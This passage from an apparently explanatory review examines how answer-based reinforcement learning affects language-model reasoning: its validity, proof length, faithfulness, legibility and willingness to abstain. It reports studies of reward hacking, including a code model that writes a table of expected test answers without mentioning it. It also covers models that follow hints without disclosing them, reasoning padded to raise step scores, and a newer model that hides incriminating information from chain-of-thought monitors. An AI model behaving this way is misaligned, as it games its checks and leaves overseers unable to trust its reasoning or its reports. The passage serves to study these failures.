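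Much stronger models made similar mistakes. On 32 problems where the small model had only ever reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 cases, Gemini-2.5-Pro's in 8 of 27, Claude 4 Sonnet's in 11 of 26 and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. These problems are unusually easy to get right for the wrong reasons, so typical rates are probably lower, and newer models may do better. All of these figures measure gaps in the verifier's coverage. We can't tell from them whether rewarding answers made the reasoning worse, because we don't have the same figures from before training.

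### Rewarding the reasoning

One remedy is to score the reasoning as well. Mang and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro write a rubric for each problem. The criteria targeted the flaws in the table, for example by requiring a solution to justify each step from earlier ones. They then trained a small model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against these rubrics, using Gemini's scores as examples. In a new training run, they replaced the answer matcher with this score and kept everything else the same.

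The share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. In a larger set of solutions that Gemini judged, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. But irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this increase to the new reward, which encouraged longer solutions and so gave the model more chances to make small mistakes.

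The rubric score also misses some flaws, as 17.6% of the solutions that scored 10 out of 10 were still flawed. Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the results. A comparison with human experts showed no bias toward the rubric-trained model, but the experiment can't separate the effect of rubrics from that of having a strong model as a teacher.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, kept the answer matcher and changed which solutions the model trained on. They first had Claude check correctly answered solutions that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote before reinforcement learning, and Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of them. One problem was to identify a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model weighed the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. Those sides would be uneven even if every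 coin were genuine, but its final answer of two weighings was correct.

The method uses a process reward model, a learned model that scores each step of a solution. The developer samples more solutions than training needs, for example 16 instead of 8. Among the solutions with correct answers, the method keeps those with the highest average step scores. It also keeps the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions as equal as possible.

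When Ye and colleagues discarded the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions, they removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% if they had discarded half at random. This cut the flawed share from 26% to about 18%, a useful but modest improvement. After training with the filter, 6% of the model's correct test answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 8% after ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 51.7% with the filter and 49.9% with ordinary GRPO.

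Adding the step scores directly to the reward worked less well. Accuracy fell to 47.3%, and the model began padding its solutions with repetitive steps that raised its average step score. The filter is harder to exploit this way because the step scores only decide which solutions to keep, and the reward still comes from the answer matcher.

Even exact step checks can damage reasoning. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with worked solutions. Their process reward was the fraction of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the worked solution, with a penalty for writing more than 1.5 times as many steps as that solution. They compared it with a reward for the final answer and with mixtures of the two.

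| Reward | Correct answers | Valid reasoning, on 45 problems | Difference in length from the worked solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 steps |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps |

Rewarding only the steps gave the highest accuracy but the least valid reasoning. The solutions were long, and GPT-4o, which classified the errors, often found contradictions in them. They may have been long because repeating correct steps can raise the reward, if the program counts repeats. Suppose the worked solution has four steps and the model writes four, three of them correct, for a reward of 0.75. Writing two of the correct steps again would raise the reward to 5/6, or about 0.83, without triggering the penalty.

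Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that step rewards produced more valid steps and lengths closer to the worked solutions, but these measurements show the opposite. Each row comes from a single training run. The drop in valid reasoning from 56% to 40% is from 25 problems to 18, which could be chance, although the drop to 10 is harder to dismiss. In the accuracy test, the original model had to answer without written reasoning, which probably exaggerates the accuracy gains. The validity figures include wrong answers, so they don't measure the coverage gap.

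Scores did not consistently rise or fall as the share of answer reward increased. An equal mixture scored 57.4%, but a mixture with 90% answer reward scored 49.3%, below the answer reward alone. Each setting was run only once, so these differences may be noise.

### Can rewarding answers improve the reasoning?

Training on final answers may improve reasoning without scoring it, because sound reasoning is more likely to lead to the right answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a proof of this for GRPO. Let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning, a the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and b the chance that flawed reasoning does. The average reward is pa + (1 − p)b. Subtracting it from the average reward for each kind of reasoning gives

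- sound reasoning: (1 − p)(a − b)
- flawed reasoning: −p(a − b)

GRPO then divides both by the standard deviation, which doesn't change their signs. So if a is greater than b, training favors sound reasoning. For example, if p is 0.3, a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, the average reward is 0.41, so sound reasoning gets 0.49 more than average and flawed reasoning gets 0.21 less.

This is the selection effect described earlier, with the same limits. In the example, 66% of correct answers have sound reasoning before training. If training made every answer correct without changing that percentage, the share of all responses with sound reasoning would rise from 30% to 66%, but the other 34% would still have flawed reasoning.

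The theorem also treats all flawed reasoning as one group, but a particular shortcut can do much better than the group's average. If recalling a memorized answer is right 80% of the time, it scores 0.39 more than the average response, so training encourages it too. Miracle steps can therefore become more common on some problems even as sound reasoning becomes more common overall.

Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, a variant of the usual Pass@K measure, to test their account. CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer, while CoT-Pass@K is the chance that at least one has both the right answer and sound reasoning. If four of eight attempts have the right answer but only one of those four has sound reasoning, Pass@2 is 79% and CoT-Pass@2 is 25%.

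They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version of it trained by RLVR. The original model's Pass@K caught up as the number of attempts grew. Other researchers had taken similar results to mean that RLVR only helps a model find solutions it could already produce. But the trained model's CoT-Pass@K stayed clearly higher on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The advantage was smaller on two other mathematics benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

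Wen and colleagues then repeated the training and checked the reasoning at different stages. On training questions that the model eventually answered correctly almost every time, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose during training. This is evidence of favorable drift, and it goes beyond the ideal case of selection, where that share stays constant.

After 400 steps, the share had reached only about 70% on the median question. By then almost every answer was correct, so most groups of attempts gave GRPO no training signal and the remaining flaws could persist.

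An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged the reasoning, and its mistakes could affect these results. Wen and colleagues note that the trained model may simply have learned to write reasoning in which this judge finds no errors. The judge played no part in the reward, so training could not optimize against it directly, but clearer writing could still cause it to miss mistakes.

They also ran a test that didn't depend only on the judge. They fine-tuned fresh copies of the original model on reasoning from different stages of training and measured the copies' accuracy. Reasoning from later stages produced more accurate copies, and copies trained on the fully trained model's reasoning nearly matched its accuracy. But later solutions with identifiable errors were also better training material than earlier ones, so this test measures usefulness more than validity.

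### Reconciling the results

Mang and colleagues found many flawed solutions from a model trained on answers, while Wen and colleagues found that such training improves reasoning. Both can be right, because training can reduce the flaws a verifier misses and still leave many. Ye and colleagues found flaws in 26% of solutions with correct answers before training and 8% after GRPO, which also suggests improvement. But the two percentages come from different sets of problems, so they aren't a clean measure of drift.

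The effect also seems to depend on whether the model learns to solve a problem reliably. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied hard problems, which small models initially solved less than 10% of the time. They call some of these problems unlearnable because the success rate stayed below 10% throughout training, even though the model occasionally found the right answer and was rewarded. Unlearnable problems made up 30.2% of the hard problems for a half-billion-parameter Qwen model.

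GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning behind this model's correct answers. The ratings improved substantially on the hard problems that the model learned to solve, but stayed low on many unlearnable ones. One unlearnable problem is to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are all at least zero. The left side equals twice the larger of x + y and z, so both must be at most 4. The region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and height 4, so its volume is 32.

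The model instead described a flat square, with some corners at negative coordinates. It calculated the square's area as 256, multiplied by one eighth for no good reason, and got 32. Extra training on similar problems and on simpler parts of the original ones helped little with unlearnable problems. Training only on the easier problems didn't improve the reasoning on them either.

Results also vary between subjects. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that two measures of reasoning improved along with accuracy on the hardest level of the MATH dataset. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), however, found direct evidence of unfavorable drift on problems that combine text and images. When training rewarded only the answer, inconsistency between the reasoning and the final answer rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. Whether the written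 reasoning produced the answer is a separate question from whether it is valid.

A model can also learn to write better solutions without understanding mistakes any better. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of training on GSM8K. They planted errors in solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers' scores stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR makes the model use its best existing reasoning more often without improving that reasoning. This favors selection of existing abilities over the new abilities Wen and colleagues describe, although Wen and colleagues studied a much larger model and harder problems.

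### Valid proofs that are hard to read

A proof checker such as Lean rejects proofs with unjustified steps. But people also read proofs to learn why a theorem is true, and a valid proof can be too long or convoluted for that.

Seed-Prover, an AI system for formal mathematics, produced a Lean proof of Problem 1 from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad that has 4,357 lines and is 16 times longer, by number of characters, than its informal counterpart (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *ProofOptimizer*). Some of the extra length is unavoidable because a formal proof has to spell out steps that a human reader would fill in. A comparison with a Lean proof of the same problem by an experienced person would better show how much is unnecessary.

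Gu and colleagues attribute the length of such proofs to training that rewards only correctness. This explanation is plausible, but they don't track how proof length changes over a prover's training. It also isn't obvious whether selecting for correctness would make proofs longer or shorter. Splitting a problem into many small cases may make a proof easier to find, but each extra line is another place where the proof can fail.

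When a shortened proof failed in Lean, Gu and colleagues asked another prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, to repair it using the error messages. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, most of the repaired proofs were longer than the original, unshortened ones. This suggests that fixing errors by adding steps could make a prover's proofs bloated even if training never favored length.

Some developers already reward more than correctness. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a Lean prover with a reward that falls as the proof gets deeper, where depth is the number of steps along its longest branch. They also removed redundant steps from the finished proofs, which simplified 59% of those with more than one step. The depth reward had therefore left some redundant steps in place, which makes sense because a redundant step on a shorter branch doesn't affect a proof's depth.

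### Training a model to shorten proofs

ProofOptimizer is a 7-billion-parameter model that Gu and colleagues trained to shorten Lean proofs without human examples of shortening. They broke solutions to existing problems into smaller theorems, removed the trivial ones, and used Goedel-Prover-V2 to prove as many of the rest as possible. This produced 145,000 training proofs.

They started with expert iteration. In each round, the model proposed four simplifications of every proof, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. If the shortest valid version was at least 20% shorter than the proof it replaced, it became a training example. The next round started from the shortened proofs, so the model could learn to shorten them further.

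They trained another version with reinforcement learning after two rounds of expert iteration. Its reward was the fraction of the proof it removed, or zero if the result was invalid or longer than the original. Cutting a proof from 100 tokens to 40, for example, earned 0.6. In a single attempt on miniF2F, a set of problems from mathematical olympiads and undergraduate courses, this version shortened proofs by an average of 63.6%, compared with 49.0% for expert iteration.

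Repeatedly shortening proofs with the expert-iteration model gave the best results. A simple program first deleted steps that did nothing. The model then proposed many shorter versions, and the shortest valid one became the starting point for the next round. Gu and colleagues used six rounds of 64 proposals and two rounds of 1,024 for miniF2F and PutnamBench, and many more proposals for four of Seed-Prover's IMO proofs.

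| Proofs | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Average reduction per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (194 proofs) | 334 | 75 | 87% |
| PutnamBench (75 proofs) | 1,468 | 811 | 57% |
| IMO 2025 (4 proofs) | 22,665 | 11,737 | 49% |

These reductions show that much of the original length was unnecessary for correctness. But long proofs, which most need shortening, shrank less. On PutnamBench, the total number of tokens fell by only 45%. The proof of IMO Problem 1 shrank by 43.8%, to 20,506 tokens. If its line count fell by the same proportion, the proof would still be about 2,450 lines long.

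Shorter proofs may also help with training. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of their base model on the original proofs and another on shortened proofs of the same theorems. The second scored about 2% better on miniF2F. Improving an unscored property seems to have made correct proofs slightly more common here.

### Is a shorter proof easier to read?

Token count is only a proxy for readability. Gu and colleagues' count ignores comments and line breaks and doesn't penalize long names, so it doesn't reward a model for deleting explanations or shortening every name to a single letter. But it also doesn't reward adding a helpful comment or splitting a proof into lemmas that a reader would recognize.

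Judging proofs by length can even favor one of the faults that Gu and colleagues criticize in machine-made proofs, the use of powerful automation where a simple step would do. A single command that searches through every case can be much shorter than an argument that explains why the theorem holds. Some of ProofOptimizer's proofs became shorter in this way, and Lean took much longer to check them.

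After shortening, 114 of the 194 miniF2F proofs were more than 10% faster to check. Gu and colleagues ran the procedure again, choosing proofs by the amount of computation Lean needed instead of by length. This raised the number that sped up this much to 138 and eliminated the short but slow proofs, though the results were slightly longer than those from the first run.

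## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

A model's written reasoning can be valid and easy to read yet play no part in producing its answer. The model can settle on an answer first and then write a derivation that supports it. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, but they test for three different properties under that name. The first is that the answer depends on the reasoning, so changing the text changes the answer. The second is that an outsider can follow the reasoning to the answer. The third is that the reasoning mentions whatever determined the answer, such as a hint in the prompt.

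Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24 and adds that a professor guessed 408, the correct answer. Each of these invented chains of thought has only one of the three properties.

| Written reasoning | Answer depends on it | Outsider can follow it | Names what decided the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private shorthand that the model needs to work out 408 but nobody else can read | Yes | No | No |
| "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so add them," from a model that had already copied the professor's guess | No | Yes | No |
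| "I'll trust the professor," from a model that would have copied the guess anyway | No | No | Yes |

The last chain fails the middle test because it never includes the number. An answer matcher passes all three responses because each ends in 408.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) define three similar properties and point out that none guarantees the others. Reasoning is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. It is complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the reasoning is known. Completeness is close to disclosure, since reasoning that leaves out a hint that changed the answer is incomplete.

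### Measuring dependence and sufficiency

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* tracks two of these properties through RLVR. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures dependence. The researchers cut the reasoning off after its first token, then after its second, and so on, and force the model to answer at each point. If p_k is the probability of the model's original answer after k tokens and p_T is its probability after all T tokens, then

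CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A CIR near zero means the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning.

The score also depends on where the decisive step comes. Suppose the answer has a probability of 5% before that step and 95% after it. Each cut before the step contributes 0.71 bits, and each later cut contributes nothing. If the step comes 90% of the way through, CIR is 0.64. If it comes 20% of the way through and the model uses the rest of the text to check its work, CIR is only 0.14, even though the answer depended on the reasoning in both cases.

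Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether an outsider could reach the answer from the text alone. A program deletes the final answer from the reasoning, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the text twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if it gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The paper acknowledges that this test is lenient, because the text can leave out steps that the second model can fill in. Taken literally, the definition also gives a 1 if the second model finds no answer either time.

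### Forty puzzle tasks

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored exercises such as small sudokus, word sorting and matrix rotation. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. The final CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means that cutting the reasoning short hardly affected the answer on those tasks.

These results support the paper's title, but they don't show that RLVR generally makes reasoning worse, since each measure fell on fewer than half of the tasks. Both measures rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where accuracy improved by less, SR fell on 63% of tasks. Fifty points isn't a strict threshold, since both measures also rose on the hardest MATH problems, where accuracy improved by 45 points (from 11% to 56%). On those problems, CIR rose from 0.23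 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

Tasks with a high SR before training tended to have a high SR afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.62). CIR showed the same pattern, but more weakly (0.40).

On some tasks the reasoning became almost empty. Futoshiki is a number puzzle similar to sudoku, with inequality signs between the cells. After training, the Qwen model's reasoning on one such puzzle was a single sentence about needing to find the correct number for each cell. A Llama model of about the same size ended up copying the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions.

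The researchers suspected that the model could learn many of these tasks without reasoning, so they trained new copies that had to answer immediately, keeping everything else the same. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, these copies were on average 5.3 points more accurate than the models that wrote reasoning. On tasks where either score had ended high, the models that wrote reasoning were 18 points more accurate.

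This fits the account of selection given earlier, since careful reasoning and filler would earn about the same reward on such tasks. CIR can also fall without any change in the text, because cutting the reasoning short makes less difference as a model gets better at answering a question directly. A falling SR is therefore better evidence that the text has become less informative.

The results may not carry over to large reasoning models. The models tested had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and could write at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning. The researchers also avoided tasks where the starting model always failed, which probably left out many that require long reasoning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SR generally rose during training, although CIR stayed near zero on some tasks. Switching from GRPO to Dr. GRPO made little difference on the five tasks where the researchers tried it.

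Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. In one of the paper's examples of improved reasoning, the task is to find the area between y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The trained model describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5. An outsider could follow this reasoning to the correct answer even though it describes the wrong shape.

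### Two remedies

The same study tried two ways of keeping the reasoning useful, starting with worked examples. The researchers chose eight tasks where both scores ended near zero, and a stronger model, o3-mini, wrote explanations for them. They fine-tuned the small model on these explanations, leaving out the final answers, then ran RLVR as before.

| Explanations used before RLVR | Final CIR | Final SR |
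|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy also ended higher, at roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of explanations, compared with about 30% without any. The small model probably could not find a useful way to work through these tasks by itself, and even a few examples gave RLVR something better to reinforce.

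Their other remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward, so it doesn't need a stronger model's explanations. Rewarding either one generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers worried that a model could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so they tested a stricter version that first removes any restatement of the question. That score also rose.

The paper's recommended SR reward is as large as the reward for a correct answer, so a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning earns 1, the same as a correct answer with insufficient reasoning. Some of the paper's sample outputs suggest that this kind of reward can encourage text that only looks like reasoning. In one task, the model had to find how many swaps would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. A model trained with the CIR reward wrote two long lists of numbers, including 992 and 689, with no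 visible connection to the string, and answered 557. The paper notes that the extra rewards don't reliably improve accuracy on tasks the starting model could hardly ever solve.

*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a less successful attempt to reward dependence, in models that can act or abstain. The reward didn't measurably improve faithfulness, and even the dependence it targeted didn't increase. One possible explanation is that deleting the reasoning disrupts a model because there is normally text in that position, whatever the text says. A model could then earn the reward by depending on the presence of reasoning rather than its content. Replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length would help distinguish the two, but the CIR reward had no such control. In *Why2Speak*, three runs with the same reward also differed more than runs with different rewards did, so a single run is weak evidence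 about which reward works.

Greater dependence on the written reasoning isn't always desirable either. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) cites earlier work in which models became less likely to follow a corrupted step after training for reasoning. Their answers may have depended less on the text, or the models may have become better at noticing mistakes. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts altered reasoning and checks how a model responds, counts silently correcting an error as a failure. Even if the final answer is right, a reader can't see how the model got to it from the flawed text. *RFEval* also found that reinforcement learning can reduce faithfulness, and that accurate models aren't necessarily faithful.

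### Naming what decided the answer

Researchers usually test disclosure by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes a model's answer, they check whether the model acknowledges this in its reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did so in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in the Anthropic tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Rewarding correct answers raised disclosure modestly at first, but the improvement then levelled off. In a separate test, models trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

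Young repeated the basic test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints included a user's suggested answer, a visual pattern and information that appeared to come from the grading system. In the 10,276 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted its disclosure rate better than its size did.

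These percentages are less certain than they look. When Young applied three classification methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The rate also depends on which text is searched. A keyword search found acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and about 28.6% of the final answers shown after them. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognized, but a short final answer also has less room to mention a hint.

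All these percentages come from finished models, so they don't measure drift. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compares DeepSeek-R1 with a DeepSeek model that wasn't trained for reasoning. R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, and the other model did so 7% of the time. The comparison suggests that reasoning training can greatly improve disclosure, but the two models differ in other ways. Chua and Evans also found evidence that training with learned reward models reduces disclosure, which could account for part of the difference.

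Jia and colleagues come closer to measuring drift because they tested models throughout training. In one experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on arithmetic problems that each included a professor's guess, which was correct 75% of the time, and they rewarded correct answers. The model increasingly copied the guess, even when the guess was wrong, but the guess appeared in its reasoning at only a low and unstable rate.

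The count of mentions is crude because it includes any reasoning that contains the guessed number. When the guess is correct, a model that works out the answer without relying on the guess will usually write the same number. The researchers therefore also changed the guess in the prompt or in the reasoning and measured which change affected the answer more. During ordinary training, the prompt's influence on the answer grew relative to that of the reasoning.

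The same thing happened with code. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model had to repair faulty programs and received reward for passing visible tests. It often wrote a table of the expected answers, much like the stored-answer program described earlier. The model soon passed almost all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Its reasoning almost never mentioned the table.

Both of these tasks offered the model a shortcut during training, but in a third experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on ordinary mathematics problems without hints. The researchers then added wrong hints to 1,000 other problems. Among the responses that followed a hint, the share that disclosed it fell as training went on. This is evidence of unfavorable drift in a property the reward did not measure. However, the set of responses that followed a hint could also have changed between checkpoints,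 which might explain part of the fall.

This result differs in direction from the Anthropic study's, where disclosure rose slightly and then levelled off. The two studies used different models and hints, so outcome rewards may not always affect disclosure in the same way.

Jia and colleagues also tried to prevent the decline without changing the reward. Their most successful method lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the parameter update. In the third experiment, it kept disclosure stable and left accuracy on normal problems unchanged. The model still followed wrong hints about as often as after ordinary training, but a reader could now see that it had. In the code experiment, the model still wrote tables of answers but mentioned them in its reasoning far more often.

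Work by Jia and colleagues also shows how a model's disclosure of what influenced its answer can differ from its dependence on its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B disclosed a hint's influence in 89.4% of cases, while a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. Yet blocking access to the reasoning changed Qwen3-8B's answers less than the distilled model's. Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure of dependence is biased. But if disclosure and dependence are independent, as they argue, the distilled model may simply have depended more on its reasoning.

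OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, has more control over its chain of thought, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The overview doesn't attribute the change to RLVR.

### Reasoning that people can read

Reasoning that nobody can read is of little use for oversight, even if it determines the answer and hides nothing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero with GRPO, starting from a base model that had not been fine-tuned on example solutions. The reward depended only on the correctness of the answer and a basic format that separated the reasoning from the answer. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response.

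R1-Zero's training included a KL penalty with a β of 0.001. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest trained version every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run, so the penalty could slow changes to the model but didn't keep the final model close to the original.

For R1, the successor, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning. During reinforcement learning, it then added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. If the target is English and 900 of 1,000 words are in English, this adds 0.9 to the reward.

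Small differences in this reward can have a large effect. Suppose all eight responses in a GRPO group are correct, but seven are entirely in English and one is 98% English. Only the language reward differs between them. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the seven English responses get an advantage of about +0.38 and the mixed one gets about −2.65. The mixed response would also get −2.65 if it were only 50% English.

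DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency gradually declined without the reward and remained stable with it. Adding the reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. This is unusually direct evidence of drift, because DeepSeek measured the same property throughout training and found that rewarding it prevented the decline. The loss in performance might be greater with a larger model or a longer run.

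Reasoning written in a single language can still be unclear. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers define legibility inconsistently. Some ask people whether they can interpret the reasoning, while others use an AI judge. A strong judge can be misleading because text that seems coherent to it may skip steps that only a strong model could fill in.

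An earlier experiment at OpenAI measured legibility by asking people to find mistakes. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones in the model's output from before this training. They were slower and less accurate with solutions it wrote after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, especially on questions that it couldn't reliably solve.

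The trained model began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. Some of the contractors' difficulty may have come from length alone, since a longer solution is harder to check in 45 seconds. Even so, an unscored property declined during training, as measured by people rather than by another model.

To reverse the decline, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller verifier. Unlike the verifiers in RLVR, this one is itself a model trained to judge whether a solution is correct. In each round, the researchers first train the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds. They then train the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it is trained to write correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the "sneaky" role, it is trained to write incorrect solutions that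 the verifier rates highly, and these become new training examples for the verifier.

The reward puts clarity ahead of correctness when a solution's verifier score is below the average for that problem. Such a solution gets −1 even if it is correct. For a solution that scores above average, the size of the reward is the margin, so one that scores 0.5 above average gets +0.5 if its correctness matches the prover's role and −0.5 if it doesn't. A stricter version that always ranked correctness first made progress less stable, possibly because the prover developed a different style for each role, which the verifier could recognize without checking the mathematics.

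By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as they could before it, and the prover was substantially more accurate. It was still less accurate than the model rewarded only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax, and suggest that a model might avoid it by keeping its own working separate from the explanation it writes for others.

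The verifier's size also mattered. The method worked with verifiers that used between about one thousandth and one sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than that range. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict, and so exploit, the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it.

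## Does the model still admit what it does not know?

An answer matcher scores "I don't know" as 0, the same as a wrong answer. A model with probability q of guessing correctly averages a score of q by guessing, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever q is above zero.

Suppose a model tries a hard question eight times and produces one lucky guess, three wrong guesses and four abstentions. Under GRPO, the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven responses gets −0.38. The advantages sum to +1.51 for the four guesses and −1.51 for the four abstentions, so training favors guessing even though most of the guesses were wrong.

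A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining the better choice. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ and an abstention scores 0, then an answer with probability q of being correct scores q − λ(1 − q) on average. This is positive only when q is greater than λ/(1 + λ), a condition known as Chow's rule. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3, when it is more than 75% likely.

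### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether training on correct answers makes models abstain less. They needed unanswerable problems, so they had OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition problems from the DeepScaleR collection. For each problem, o3-mini could delete a necessary fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, refer to something the problem never mentions, or delete the question itself.

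In one of the original problems, someone writes consecutive whole numbers beginning with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the remaining numbers is 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. The altered version leaves out "beginning with 1", so the erased number could also be 37, if the numbers run from 27 to 44. A model trained in the usual way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

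Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered and found that 86.93% had become unanswerable. Some of the "unanswerable" training problems therefore probably still had answers, but people verified all 246 in the test set.

Shi and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and told them in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. After ordinary training on solvable problems, all four refused less often on three sets of unanswerable questions. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%, a relative reduction of 73%. The largest reported reductions were over 80%. This is direct evidence of unfavorable drift, although the models already answered most unanswerable questions before training.

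They then repeated the training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The table compares refusal rates after ordinary training and after training on this mixture.

| Model | Word problems | Altered competition problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% |
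| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% |

The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by five points or less, though the three Qwen models lost seven to ten points on a small set of competition problems. When half the training data was unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

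Shi and colleagues conclude from the factual questions that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. That conclusion may be too strong. All 1,032 factual questions were unanswerable, and all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model could have scored 100% on the factual questions by refusing every one.

### Refusal in later models

A good test also counts how often a model refuses questions that have answers. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) counted these refusals for several existing models and for their own model, also called Abstain-R1, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that they fine-tuned and then trained with GRPO.

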